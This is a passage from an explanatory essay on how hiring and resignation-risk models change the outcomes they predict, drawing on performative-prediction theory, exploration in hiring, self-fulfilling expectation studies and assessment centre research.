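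They also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these, the company hired 8.5 per cent of those with high UCB scores and 6.3 per cent of those with low ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but judging by the standard errors, it could easily be due to chance. It seems safe to conclude that both models ranked applicants better than the recruiters did, but it is much less certain that they would have tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire.

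### What exploration costs, and who pays

The estimated hiring rate among interviewed candidates was 27 per cent for the UCB model and 32 per cent for the supervised model. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that exploring led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. The gap had closed by the end of the period, and Li and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two models' hiring rates over time.

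They also found no sign that either model learned anything during those 16 months. One reason is that they could add an outcome to a model's data only if a recruiter had interviewed the same person. If the UCB model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five, it learned from five. The evidence that exploration helps through learning comes from simulations. When the researchers made Black applicants steadily more likely to be hired, the UCB model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model did. When they made a minority group less likely to be hired, the UCB model selected far fewer people from that group. The real data show that interviewing people with unusual records had little downside, but they don't show that the company would have gained from what it learned.

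The outcome used to judge the models also limits the findings. Being hired after an interview, like being promoted, partly reflects the shared preferences of the people who decide, and a model that explores will learn those preferences faster. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires. Among them, recruiters' preferences were negatively related to top ratings, while the models' scores had weak positive relations, not all statistically significant. This is slightly reassuring, but the 180 are a highly selected group.

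Hiring partly to learn also raises a problem of fairness between applicants. Two people with the same predicted chance of success can get different scores because one has a rarer background. An employer can argue that it knows little about some groups because of its own past choices, and that without a scoring bonus those groups may never get a chance to prove the model wrong. But the number of interviews is fixed, so somebody with a common background loses a place for reasons unrelated to their merits. At this company, the Asian share of interviewees would have fallen from 57 per cent to 43 per cent.

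Who benefits depends on which characteristics the employer gives the model. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share of the UCB model's choices fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose to 63 per cent and the white share fell from 33 to 23. With ethnicity hidden, Asian applicants no longer had that trait in common in the data, so their education and work histories made them look more unusual. The estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. American and European law restrict treating people differently by race or sex, so hiding these characteristics also reduces legal risk.

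The supervised model did much worse when the researchers made it fill a quota, choosing interviewees in proportion to the makeup of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to the model having to fill its quota within every 100 applicants, however strong or weak that batch was. A quota spread over a year might lower the hiring rate less.

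More is at stake when the criterion is retention or performance than when it is passing an interview. An interview takes a few hours and gives an answer within weeks, and an applicant who fails it is not much worse off. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) presents related methods for deciding who should go on to later, more expensive stages of screening. In simulations with admissions data from an American graduate programme, these methods chose better candidates or spent less than the existing process. But interviews can't show whether career changers would stay for a year. To find out, a company has to hire some and wait, and those who don't last may have given up other jobs to join. If it hired 30 and 15 stayed, the margin of error on their retention rate would still be about 18 percentage points either way.

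## How acting on a prediction changes the outcome

An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. It does learn which of its current employees resign, but once managers have acted on resignation-risk scores, who resigns depends partly on what the managers did. The employer then doesn't know who would have resigned if nobody had acted on the scores.

### From a score to a resignation

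Employers usually say they calculate these scores to keep people. INFORMS (2013), a professional society for operations research, reported that HP gave each of its more than 330,000 workers a "Flight Risk" score to focus its retention efforts. But spending on retention usually depends on a person's performance and potential as well as the risk of leaving, according to Ribes and Touahri (2017) in *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design*. The same score can therefore lead a manager to arrange a raise for a flagged employee they think highly of, or to give up on one they don't.

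Predicting that an employee will leave can make them more likely to go, most obviously by affecting training and promotion. A manager with one place on a course has a reason to give it to someone who is expected to stay. The flagged employee misses the course and the promotion it would have led to, and starts looking for another job. *I built a machine learning model to predict who leaves tech jobs* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a study of 205 tech workers in which promotions and internal moves were among the strongest predictors of staying. This is only an association in a small sample, but it is consistent with missed promotions leading people to leave.

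A missed promotion can also raise an employee's next flight-risk score, because time since the last promotion is among the usual inputs to flight-risk software, according to SHRM, an American association of HR professionals. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a feature feedback loop, in which a decision based on a model's output changes one of the model's inputs, which leads to another decision of the same kind.

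A manager can also drive someone out without a formal decision, by giving them duller work or less attention. *Pygmalion in the Pipeline* proposes that managers' low expectations make new hires see less of a future at the company. Harvard D3's *Turning Flight Risk into Opportunity*, a post about Credit Suisse's programme, raises the concern that managers could replace the employees a warning was meant to help them keep. Those employees would then be dismissed before they could resign.

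A retention offer, such as a raise, a transfer or a conversation about what the employee wants to do next, has the opposite effect if it succeeds. It also gives other staff a reason to look like a flight risk. LinkedIn activity is another input on SHRM's list, and employees who hear that updating a profile tends to bring a raise may update theirs.

Nobody seems to have counted how often managers respond in each way. SHRM reports that experts think companies too often use the scores in suspect or harmful ways and don't always train managers to handle them. A consultant quoted by UNLEASH (2026), an HR news site, describes managers who receive growing lists of people at risk of leaving, with little guidance on what to do. These are impressions, but they are a reason not to assume that every manager tries to keep the people who are flagged.

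### One model and two uses

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and its model flags 200 of them as likely to leave within a year. If nobody acted on the flags, 20 per cent of the flagged staff and 10 per cent of the others would leave in that time. If managers stopped investing in the flagged staff, 35 per cent of them would leave. If the company instead made them a retention offer, 10 per cent would leave. In every case, 10 per cent of the other 800 would leave.

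| | Flagged staff who leave | Other staff who leave | All departures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 40 | 80 | 120 | 0.58 |
| Managers stop investing | 70 | 80 | 150 | 0.66 |
| Retention offer | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.50 |

For a simple flag, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of leavers who were flagged and the share of stayers who were flagged. Without action, those shares are 33 and 18 per cent. When managers stop investing, they are 47 and 15 per cent, so the flag appears to separate leavers from stayers much better. After the retention offer, both are 20 per cent, and the flag appears useless. If the offer had worked even better and only 5 per cent of flagged staff had left, departures would have fallen to 90 and the AUC to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

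The model is the same in every row, but its prediction was self-fulfilling in the second, where it led to actions that made the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating in the third, where it led to actions that made that outcome less likely. A company that judged the model by its AUC would keep the use that caused 30 employees to leave and drop the one that kept 20 from leaving. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the same problem in American schools, which use early-warning systems to find pupils at risk of not graduating. If a school helps those pupils and they graduate, the warnings appear to have been wrong.

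Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction, which help show where the harmful use could have stopped. Somebody must believe the prediction, somebody must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must then occur. If no manager opens the dashboard that shows a score, nobody acts on it, so the second condition is not met. The third is probably not met when a course is withheld from somebody who never wanted it, because the outcome is unlikely to change.

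Mertens also explains why the people involved are unlikely to notice that acting on the predictions caused some of the departures. If losing investment made nobody stay, 40 of the 70 flagged leavers would have left anyway, and the other 30 left because of how managers treated them. The company can't tell from its records who belongs to which group. When a manager gives up on somebody and that person leaves, the manager takes it as evidence that the score was right, so there is no wrong prediction to reveal the mistake.

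### When the employer decides the outcome

Employees decide whether to resign, however much their managers contributed to the decision, but the employer decides whom to promote. Suppose a company gives 1,000 employees random scores for "promotion potential", considers only the 300 with the highest scores, and promotes 100 of those at random. The AUC would still be 0.89, because each promoted employee outranks all 700 people whom the company never considered and, on average, half of the 200 it considered but didn't promote.

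This is the most extreme form of criterion contamination, in which a score influences the outcome used to judge it. If a low promotion score rules somebody out, the prediction that they won't be promoted always comes true, whereas an employee with a low resignation-risk score may still leave. To test the promotion scores, the company would need an outcome that it doesn't decide by looking at them. It could use the later results of the teams that the 100 go on to manage, but it would still learn nothing about the 700.

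Dismissals can turn a resignation model into a case of this kind, depending on how the company defines the criterion. Suppose managers in the example dismiss 30 of the 200 flagged staff without regard to who was about to leave. About six of the 30 would have resigned, which leaves 34 resignations among the flagged staff. If the criterion is any departure, as it was in the Mexican hiring data, the AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.64 because every dismissal counts as a correct prediction. If the criterion is resignation and dismissed staff count as not having resigned, as in Hess's contact-centre data, the AUC falls to 0.56.

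### When a higher AUC means harm

An employer can sometimes tell from a change in a model's AUC whether using the model helped or hurt. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves when this is possible for models that guide medical treatment.

The paper begins with a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment now die sooner. The model had already predicted shorter survival for these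 patients, so it distinguishes those who die sooner from those who live longer at least as well as before.

The general argument requires two groups of patients, only one of which is treated differently once the model is in use. If the AUC goes up, the gap in outcomes between the groups has widened, either because the group with the better prognosis did even better or because the other group did even worse. Which of these happened depends on whom the hospital treated before it used the model to treat only patients with a good prognosis. If it used to treat everybody, patients with a poor prognosis lost treatment, so a higher AUC means they were harmed. If it used to treat nobody, patients with a good prognosis gained treatment, so a higher AUC means they benefited.

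The same reasoning covers four ways of using the flags in the example, each starting from 120 departures and an AUC of 0.58:

| Before the flags | After the flags | Departures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets training | Only unflagged staff get it | 150 | 0.66 |
| Nobody has a mentor | Only unflagged staff get one | 80 | 0.66 |
| Nobody gets a retention offer | Only flagged staff get one | 100 | 0.50 |
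| Everyone has career talks | Only flagged staff have them | 160 | 0.53 |

The second row shows the outcome if mentors halve the leaving rate of unflagged staff from 10 to 5 per cent, and the fourth shows the outcome if losing career talks raises it to 15 per cent. The first two rows have the same AUC, but the company loses nearly twice as many people in one as in the other.

A model's accuracy before anyone uses it doesn't protect against harm, because harm depends only on who gains or loses a treatment and whether that treatment works for them. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful uses could raise the model's AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

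Calibration is more informative here. The original model gave flagged staff a 20 per cent risk of leaving, so a calibration check would show an error both when managers stopped investing in them and 35 per cent left, and when they got a retention offer and 10 per cent left. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after people use it to decide treatment only if, for each type of person, the treatment stayed the same or the change did not affect the outcome. A resignation model that stays perfectly calibrated in use has therefore not reduced resignations in either group.

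Poor calibration alone does not show what caused it. If a company borrows a model and 35 per cent of the people with a 20 per cent score leave, its managers may have driven them out by acting on the scores, or the company may have higher turnover overall than the employer where the model was built. If unflagged staff left at the predicted rate of 10 per cent, a general difference in turnover is less likely, though the relation between inputs and outcome could still differ at the new employer.

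### Which assumptions hold at work

The medical proof assumes that the earlier policy was the same for everyone. This is realistic for a new retention bonus, which nobody received before, but less realistic for training or attention, because managers already had favourites. Ribes and Touahri describe managers who label each employee high or low risk every year on intuition alone. If managers were already neglecting half of the people the model flags, the flags will change the treatment of only some of them, and possibly some unflagged people. The rule for interpreting a change in AUC then no longer applies.

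The proof also assumes that everyone above the cut-off gets the same treatment. Suppose half the flagged staff in the example have managers who give up on them and half have managers who make retention offers. In the first group, 35 of 100 people leave, and in the second, 10 of 100 leave. Total departures are 125 and the AUC is 0.59, both close to what they would have been without any action. The company could conclude that the scores had no effect, although managers' responses to them caused 15 people to leave and 10 others to stay. This may be the most realistic version of the example when managers get a list and no guidance.

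In the hospital example, withdrawing treatment from one patient doesn't affect another. At work, withdrawing support from one employee often affects others, because managers can spend the money on them instead. If managers moved the flagged employees' training budget to the other 800 staff and this cut that group's leaving rate from 10 to 6 per cent, total departures would be 118, two fewer than with no action, though the flagged employees would still be worse off. The AUC would rise to 0.72. Departures can also prompt other departures, which would raise the total.

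The rule from van Amsterdam and colleagues also requires the mix of people to stay the same. A hospital can compare similar groups of patients in successive years, but a company that loses 150 people has to hire replacements, and new staff often leave at higher rates. A recession or a new competitor nearby would also change the leaving rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial, and offer their rule only as a way to check for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without proper testing.

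The idea of harm is the hardest part to apply from medicine to employment. Doctors and patients both want the patient to live, but an employer and an employee may disagree about whether a resignation is bad, since the employee may be leaving for a better job. The 30 extra departures are a loss to the company only if it wanted to keep those people, and a loss to the employees only if they would have preferred to stay and be trained.

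A model can have a good AUC after deployment even though using it made things worse. This result does carry over without the more demanding assumptions, since the example in the first table is enough to prove it.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model helped to cause

Companies usually retrain a miscalibrated model on recent records. In the harmful version of the example, the retrained model would estimate flagged staff's risk of leaving at 35 per cent. If managers kept neglecting them, 35 per cent would leave again, and the company would no longer see the calibration error that could have revealed the problem.

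Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a theory of this process. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. They replace the fixed data with D(θ), the data that arise when somebody uses a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of that model is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is a person's record and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for error. Since θ appears in both the loss and the data, there are two ways to reduce this risk. One is to predict the existing outcomes better, and the other is to change the outcomes into ones that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, call the first learning and the second steering.

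The example shows which kinds of steering can lower a model's loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for leaving, 0 for staying), the original model's average loss is 0.104 when nobody acts, 0.122 when managers stop investing and 0.092 after the retention offer. Unlike AUC, squared error ranks the three uses correctly, but only because outcomes become more predictable as a leaving rate falls from 20 per cent towards zero. They also become more predictable as the rate rises towards 100 per cent. If the company gave all flagged staff a score of 100 per cent and dismissed them, counting dismissals as departures, the average loss would be lowest, at 0.072.

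Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively optimal models from performatively stable ones. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model the company could use. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it changes nothing. The company can check for stability by retraining once, but it can't check for optimality that way. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that checking for optimality would require knowing what would happen under every other model too.

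The same workforce can have more than one stable model. Suppose managers stop investing in anyone whose score is above 25 per cent. If a model gives the 200 employees a score of 20 per cent, which is their true risk of leaving when managers take no action, managers keep investing in them, 20 per cent leave, and retraining produces the same score. If the company instead borrows a model from an employer with higher turnover, and that model gives the same 200 people a score of 30 per cent, managers stop investing in them and 35 per cent leave. After retraining, the model gives them a score of 35 per cent, and 35 per cent leave again the following year.

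Both models are stable, and each fits its own data as well as any model could. The first is associated with 120 departures a year and the second with 150. The borrowed scores that led to the second model were too high, and a base-rate correction before anyone saw them would have prevented the extra departures. The company would probably think instead that the scores had been slightly too low and that retraining had fixed them. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own views confirmed but don't find out whether those views make sense anywhere else.

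A stable model can also hide later improvements, much as a hiring model can keep rejecting a group that it underrates. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that excludes some patients from a form of life support because they are unlikely to survive, so doctors won't notice if the technology improves enough to help these patients.

Repeated retraining doesn't always lead to stable predictions. Suppose the company retrains the model each year on the latest year's data and makes its retention offer to everyone whose score is above 15 per cent. In the first year, flagged staff score 20 per cent, get the offer, and leave at a rate of 10 per cent. The retrained model scores them at 10 per cent, so in the second year they get no offer and 20 per cent leave. The third year repeats the first, and total departures keep alternating between 100 and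 120. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that alternates in the same way.

They also prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond gradually enough to changes in the model. A cut-off breaks the second condition, because a tiny change in a score can determine whether someone gets an offer. Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Miller and colleagues give an abstract example. With simple numbers filled in, the model has one parameter θ, using it produces data equal to 0.6θ, and the loss on data z is θ²/2 − θz. Setting θ equal to z minimises the loss for any given z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 and moves it towards zero. But the performative risk is 0.5θ² − 0.6θ², or −0.1θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst available model.

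The company that alternates between making offers and withdrawing them could solve its problem by having the model always estimate the risk of leaving without an offer. Flagged staff would then keep their 20 per cent scores and their offers, and the company would lose 100 people every year. The scores would look too high, since only 10 per cent of the flagged staff would leave each year. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original theory leaves out the case where no model is in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. An employer needs that comparison to decide whether to use scores at all.

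The no-action risk becomes difficult to estimate once the scores are in use. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a score is a fixed function of a person's record, the data alone can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the record, because everyone with the same record has the same score. For example, if all flagged employees lose their training, a 35 per cent leaving rate among them could reflect either the sort of people they are or the loss of training. The two effects can be separated in some cases, such as when scores contain a random element, but only if the company has stored the scores it used, because records and outcomes alone don't show which employees its managers were warned about.

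Acting on predictions also affects whether a model works at another employer. A model trained at an employer that already uses scores learns the effects of managers' reactions along with employees' behaviour. In the harmful version of the example, it would learn that people with certain records have a 35 per cent chance of leaving. At a second employer with identical staff, where managers ignore the scores, 20 per cent of such people would leave, so the model would overestimate their risk.

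### Accurate predictions that are not worth having

Long before companies scored their staff, economists debated whether anyone could predict outcomes that change in response to the prediction. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast must remain correct after publication if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph that plots the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. A continuous line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast equals the outcome at that point.

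This argument does not apply to the company with a 15 per cent cut-off for retention offers, because its line has a jump. No single score for flagged staff can match the share who then leave. If the score is 15 per cent or less, they get no offer and 20 per cent leave, while if it is higher, they get an offer and 10 per cent leave.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is possible even then, if the scores can be partly random. The company could randomly give half of its 200 flagged staff a score of 15 per cent and the other half 15.1 per cent. The first 100 get no offer and 20 leave, while the second 100 get an offer and 10 leave. In total, 15 per cent leave, almost exactly as predicted. Perdomo also shows that algorithms can find such scores efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react. But the algorithms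 learn from a long sequence of predictions and outcomes, which is a serious obstacle when the company must wait a year for each outcome.

These scores pass any test that treats 15 and 15.1 per cent as practically the same. But the company made them accurate by withholding a useful offer from half of the people who needed it, and it loses 110 employees instead of 100. Perdomo's scores can be calibrated and still change what happens, because they need to match only the outcomes that occur once they are in use. This is consistent with van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has no effect.

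Perdomo's own example is more extreme. Suppose the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A mix of forecasts of 50 per cent and very slightly more is nearly perfectly calibrated, but about half of the events happen and the forecasts don't help identify which. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce in this setting. A forecast of 0 per cent would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01.

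A forecast of 100 per cent would also have an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event were a resignation, a company that judged forecasts by their error alone would have no reason to prefer keeping nearly all its staff to losing nearly all of them.

Kim and Perdomo separate predicting an outcome from influencing it, and restrict their theory to what they call outcome performativity, where a prediction or decision can change a person's outcome but not the record on which it was based. This assumption fits a single year of resignation scores fairly well, since a retention offer in June can't change somebody's attendance in May. It fits less well over several years, because a withheld promotion becomes part of the record. It also doesn't cover staff who change their behaviour to influence their scores.

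Under this restriction, the useful quantity is p*(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome for a person with record x if the employer takes decision ŷ. For a flagged employee in the example, this probability is 20 per cent without an offer and 10 per cent with one. Neither probability depends on which employees the company chooses to make offers to, so acting on the predictions does not create a cycle of retraining.

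The company can then choose its own objective. If it wants as few departures as possible, it should make all 200 offers. If it also counts the cost of the offers, it should make them only if they cost less than the 20 resignations they would prevent. Kim and Perdomo prove that one model of this kind can support near-optimal decisions for many different objectives, including conflicting ones, without being retrained for each one.

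Their method for learning such a model needs data in which the decisions were random, such as records from a year when the company made offers to a random half of its staff. Ordinary resignation records show how many people left given what their managers did, so they can't provide the 10 per cent figure if nobody has ever received an offer.

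## Evidence that expectations and scores affect careers

The leaving rates in the 1,000-employee example were invented, so they don't show how often scores change careers in practice. To measure that directly, a company would have to score individual employees, choose at random which managers see the scores, and follow the employees for a year or more. Each of the best-known studies lacks some part of this design, and those with the clearest evidence of cause and effect tend to involve something quite unlike a model's score.

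### Biased managers in French supermarkets

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers at 34 shops of a French grocery chain. The cashiers had six-month contracts, and 28 per cent had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. They worked under different managers on different days. Senior staff could ask for particular shifts, but new cashiers could not. A computer program scheduled the new cashiers to meet expected demand, so which manager they had on a given day was close to random.

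The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, in which a manager sorts names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as fast as possible. In one round, North African names go to the same side as words such as "incompetent". In another, French names go to the same side as those words. A manager who is faster in the first round than in the second gets a higher bias score. Two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias.

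Biased managers might also be worse managers in general, so Glover and colleagues compared how minority and majority cashiers' performance changed between managers. Suppose a minority cashier scans 18.6 articles a minute under one manager and 18.1 under a more biased one, while a majority cashier scans 18.4 and 18.5. The minority cashier slows by 0.5 and the majority cashier speeds up by 0.1, so the estimated effect of the extra bias on the minority cashier is −0.6 articles a minute.

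The real effects of a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher were as follows:

| Outcome | Average for new cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1.0 percentage point more |
| Time at work, compared with schedule | About 0 minutes | 3.3 minutes less per day |
| Articles scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 29 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

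The effect on scanning is only 1.5 per cent, but the effect on absence is large compared with average absence. The true effects may be larger, because people's test scores vary a good deal from one sitting to the next. Glover and colleagues estimate that this noise alone could have reduced the measured effects by a factor of about 1.8.

Overall, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. But on days when they worked mostly with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9 per cent more customers than majority cashiers. A model trained on the chain's records would predict equal productivity for the two groups, so it would underrate minority cashiers at an employer with less biased managers.

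Glover and colleagues think that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them. Biased managers also less often asked them to clean, the least popular task, which fits avoidance better than hostility.

The survey's evidence on contact itself is weaker. Cashiers scanned 1.5 more articles a minute under managers they later remembered, and minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 articles a minute, less than a tenth of the 0.28 in the table. Contact measured this way accounts for little of the effect, but reduced contact could still be the explanation, because remembering a manager months later is a crude measure of it.

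The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the period studied, so bad experiences with minority staff might have caused some of the bias. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely because 85 per cent of the managers had been at their shop for over ten years and had supervised many more people than just the cashiers in the study.

A manager's bias towards a group is quite different from a score for an individual, and nobody had told these managers what to expect of their cashiers. The study also didn't measure effects on careers. The chain offers a longer contract to between 30 and 40 per cent of new cashiers, based partly on their performance and managers' opinions, but the researchers had no data on who got one. They did find that after a day with a more biased manager, minority cashiers scanned more slowly for the rest of the week. If the effects of low expectations last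 beyond the shift, a flag that stays on someone's record all year could do more harm than one day with a biased manager.

### First impressions of new hires

*Pygmalion in the Pipeline* is more like a study of model scores, because it measured managers' expectations of individual new hires and recorded who resigned. The researchers invited all 2,303 new hires at a financial services company, most of them call-centre staff, to take part. In the first week, managers rated each new hire on statements such as whether the person had all the skills to do the job very well. Three months later, the new hires rated their own abilities and their satisfaction with their supervisor, and two months after that they rated their prospects at the company. The company then supplied its records of resignations over roughly the following year.

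Only 228 people, about a tenth of those invited, had complete data and belonged to the groups the researchers compared. Managers rated Black and Hispanic new hires slightly lower than White ones, although the managers had only just met the new hires and had usually played no part in hiring them. Low ratings predicted lower self-confidence three months later, but only among people who were dissatisfied with their supervision. Less confident people saw less of a future at the company, and those who saw less of a future there were more likely to resign.

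The researchers' figures give little support to their conclusion that managers' biases help to explain why minority staff leave more often. Among new hires, 56.5 per cent of Black and Hispanic staff left, compared with 44.0 per cent of White staff, but the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance. The estimated effect of race on resignations through the whole chain of expectations and confidence was close to zero and not statistically significant.

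Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that lower ratings account for only a tiny part of the 12.5-percentage-point gap in leaving. Managers rated Black and Hispanic new hires 0.10 points lower. Even if this lowered the new hires' own confidence by the same 0.10, which is a generous assumption, the effect would be small. Each point of confidence went with 0.16 points of perceived career future, so perceived future would fall by 0.016. Each extra point of perceived future multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.70, so that fall would raise a 44.0 per cent risk of leaving to about 44.1 per cent.

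The study also can't separate a manager's influence from the manager's good judgement. The researchers acknowledge that managers may have correctly seen less potential in the people whose confidence later fell. A resignation model has the same ambiguity, because the people it flags were already more likely to leave.

### Labels that researchers made up

Experiments can remove this ambiguity by creating false expectations. Researchers choose trainees at random and tell the instructor that they have unusual potential. If those trainees go on to do better than the rest, the label must have caused it. The label is the closest experimental equivalent to a model's score because it comes from outside, describes individuals and reaches someone with power over them.

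*Ancient Pygmalion joins contemporary management* (2000) pooled 17 studies of adults in training or at work, with 2,874 participants. Raising a leader's expectations improved performance by an average of 1.13 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the high-expectation group ahead of about 87 per cent of the comparison group.

An effect that large would make a random label look like an excellent predictor of performance. If half the people in a study have the label, an effect of 1.13 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49 between the label and later performance. An employer that used the label as a score and compared it with later performance would find it about as accurate as the oil company's biodata key was at other organisations.

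Few employers should expect an effect that large. It varied widely between studies, and it was larger in the military, among men and among people whose leaders had at first expected little of them. An army instructor controls most of a trainee's day, and the performance measures included exam scores and physical output, which respond quickly to extra teaching. The review called for more research in businesses and in ongoing work. Resignation also differs from these measures because it depends on other employers as well as the manager.

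The experiments also raised expectations, whereas a resignation flag usually lowers a manager's expectation that an employee will stay. Losing attention may not harm an employee as much as extra attention helps a trainee. The experiments may more closely resemble cases where managers invest more in employees because of their low risk scores or high promotion scores. Those employees' success would make the model look accurate even if nobody had neglected the others.

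How well the manager already knows the employee probably matters too. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) compared 18 experiments in which researchers gave teachers false grounds for expecting more of certain pupils. The better the teachers already knew the pupils, the smaller the effect on the pupils' IQ. If managers behave like teachers, a score should most affect recent hires and people who have just changed managers. It may have little effect on someone who has worked for the same manager for ten years.

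### Assessment centres and promotion

Companies used assessment centres to score their employees decades before HR software could do so. Candidates spend one to several days on exercises such as group discussions and sorting through a manager's in-tray. Trained assessors, usually managers from the same company, combine their observations into an overall rating of each candidate's potential.

In 1956, the American telephone company AT&T became the first business to use the method, for its Management Progress Study. Douglas Bray designed the study to follow managers' careers over many years. *Reminiscing in Tempo* (Bray, 2024) describes AT&T as a company with a million employees that filled its higher posts from within, so how far a participant rose depended on AT&T's own managers.

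Bray's team did not show the ratings to the people who decided promotions, because the ratings could have influenced those decisions and inflated the correlation between ratings and later rank, a problem called criterion contamination. Bray had dealt with a related problem while helping to test radar observers during the Second World War. His unit appointed separate examiners so that the observers' instructors did not also judge them.

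Because it withheld the results, AT&T could not use ratings it had paid for to choose among the participants. Most companies that adopted the method wanted it for such decisions. In the studies reviewed in *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987), 46 per cent of the centres existed to help decide promotions and only 6 per cent were for basic research.

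Richard Klimoski and William Strickland questioned in 1977 what the resulting correlations meant. Assessment centres seemed better at predicting who would advance than who would perform well. Klimoski and Strickland suggested that assessors might have a good sense of what their company rewards, and so be good at guessing whom it would promote. In 1987 Klimoski and Mary Brickner set out several reasons why ratings might predict success without measuring managerial ability. The ratings might be self-fulfilling, either because decision-makers saw them and acted on them or because candidates gained or lost confidence after hearing how they had done.

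As with the oil company's biodata key, the ratings could predict promotion just because assessors and bosses favour the same people, such as confident talkers. This could happen even if nobody looked at the ratings again and they changed no one's career. Keeping results secret, as Bray's team did, prevents the ratings from influencing promotions but does not rule out shared preferences.

### How much the null result rules out

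Gaugler and colleagues pooled 107 validity coefficients from 47 studies and found an average of 0.37 after correction. They also judged how likely it was that knowledge of the ratings had contaminated the criterion in each case. If contamination inflated validity, the coefficients at greater risk of it should have been higher, but the correlation between risk and validity was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

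The researchers also compared studies by design:

| Design | Coefficients | Average validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments that made no use of the ratings | 15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Later outcomes, no feedback to candidates | 14 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Later outcomes, with feedback to candidates | 59 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Current managers, tested at one time | 15 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The experiments found about as much validity as the other studies. They would have found very little if most of the validity came from people acting on the ratings, so this is good evidence that assessment centres predict something even when nobody uses their results.

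*New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems* (Russell and Kuhnert, 1992) describes a one-day assessment centre that a university ran for local managers, using assessors from around the country. The university never gave the results to the managers' employers. The overall rating still had a correlation of 0.26 with supervisors' later judgements of performance, close to the average of 0.25, before correction, for performance ratings in Gaugler and colleagues' review.

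A modest effect of contamination is harder to rule out. Gaugler and colleagues graded the risk of contamination on four levels, with 50 coefficients at the lowest and only 5 at the highest, where contamination could explain most of the result. Given the spread of the coefficients, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.07 is consistent with validity rising by up to about 0.07 from the lowest level to the highest. Many coefficients came from the same studies, and if each study counts only once, the limit is nearer 0.12, about a third of the average validity.

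These limits also assume that the judgements of risk were accurate. Gaugler and colleagues made them from written reports and complain that many left out basic information. If a report didn't mention that promotion panels had read the ratings, the reviewers could easily have judged the risk for its results too low, which would make any effect of contamination look smaller.

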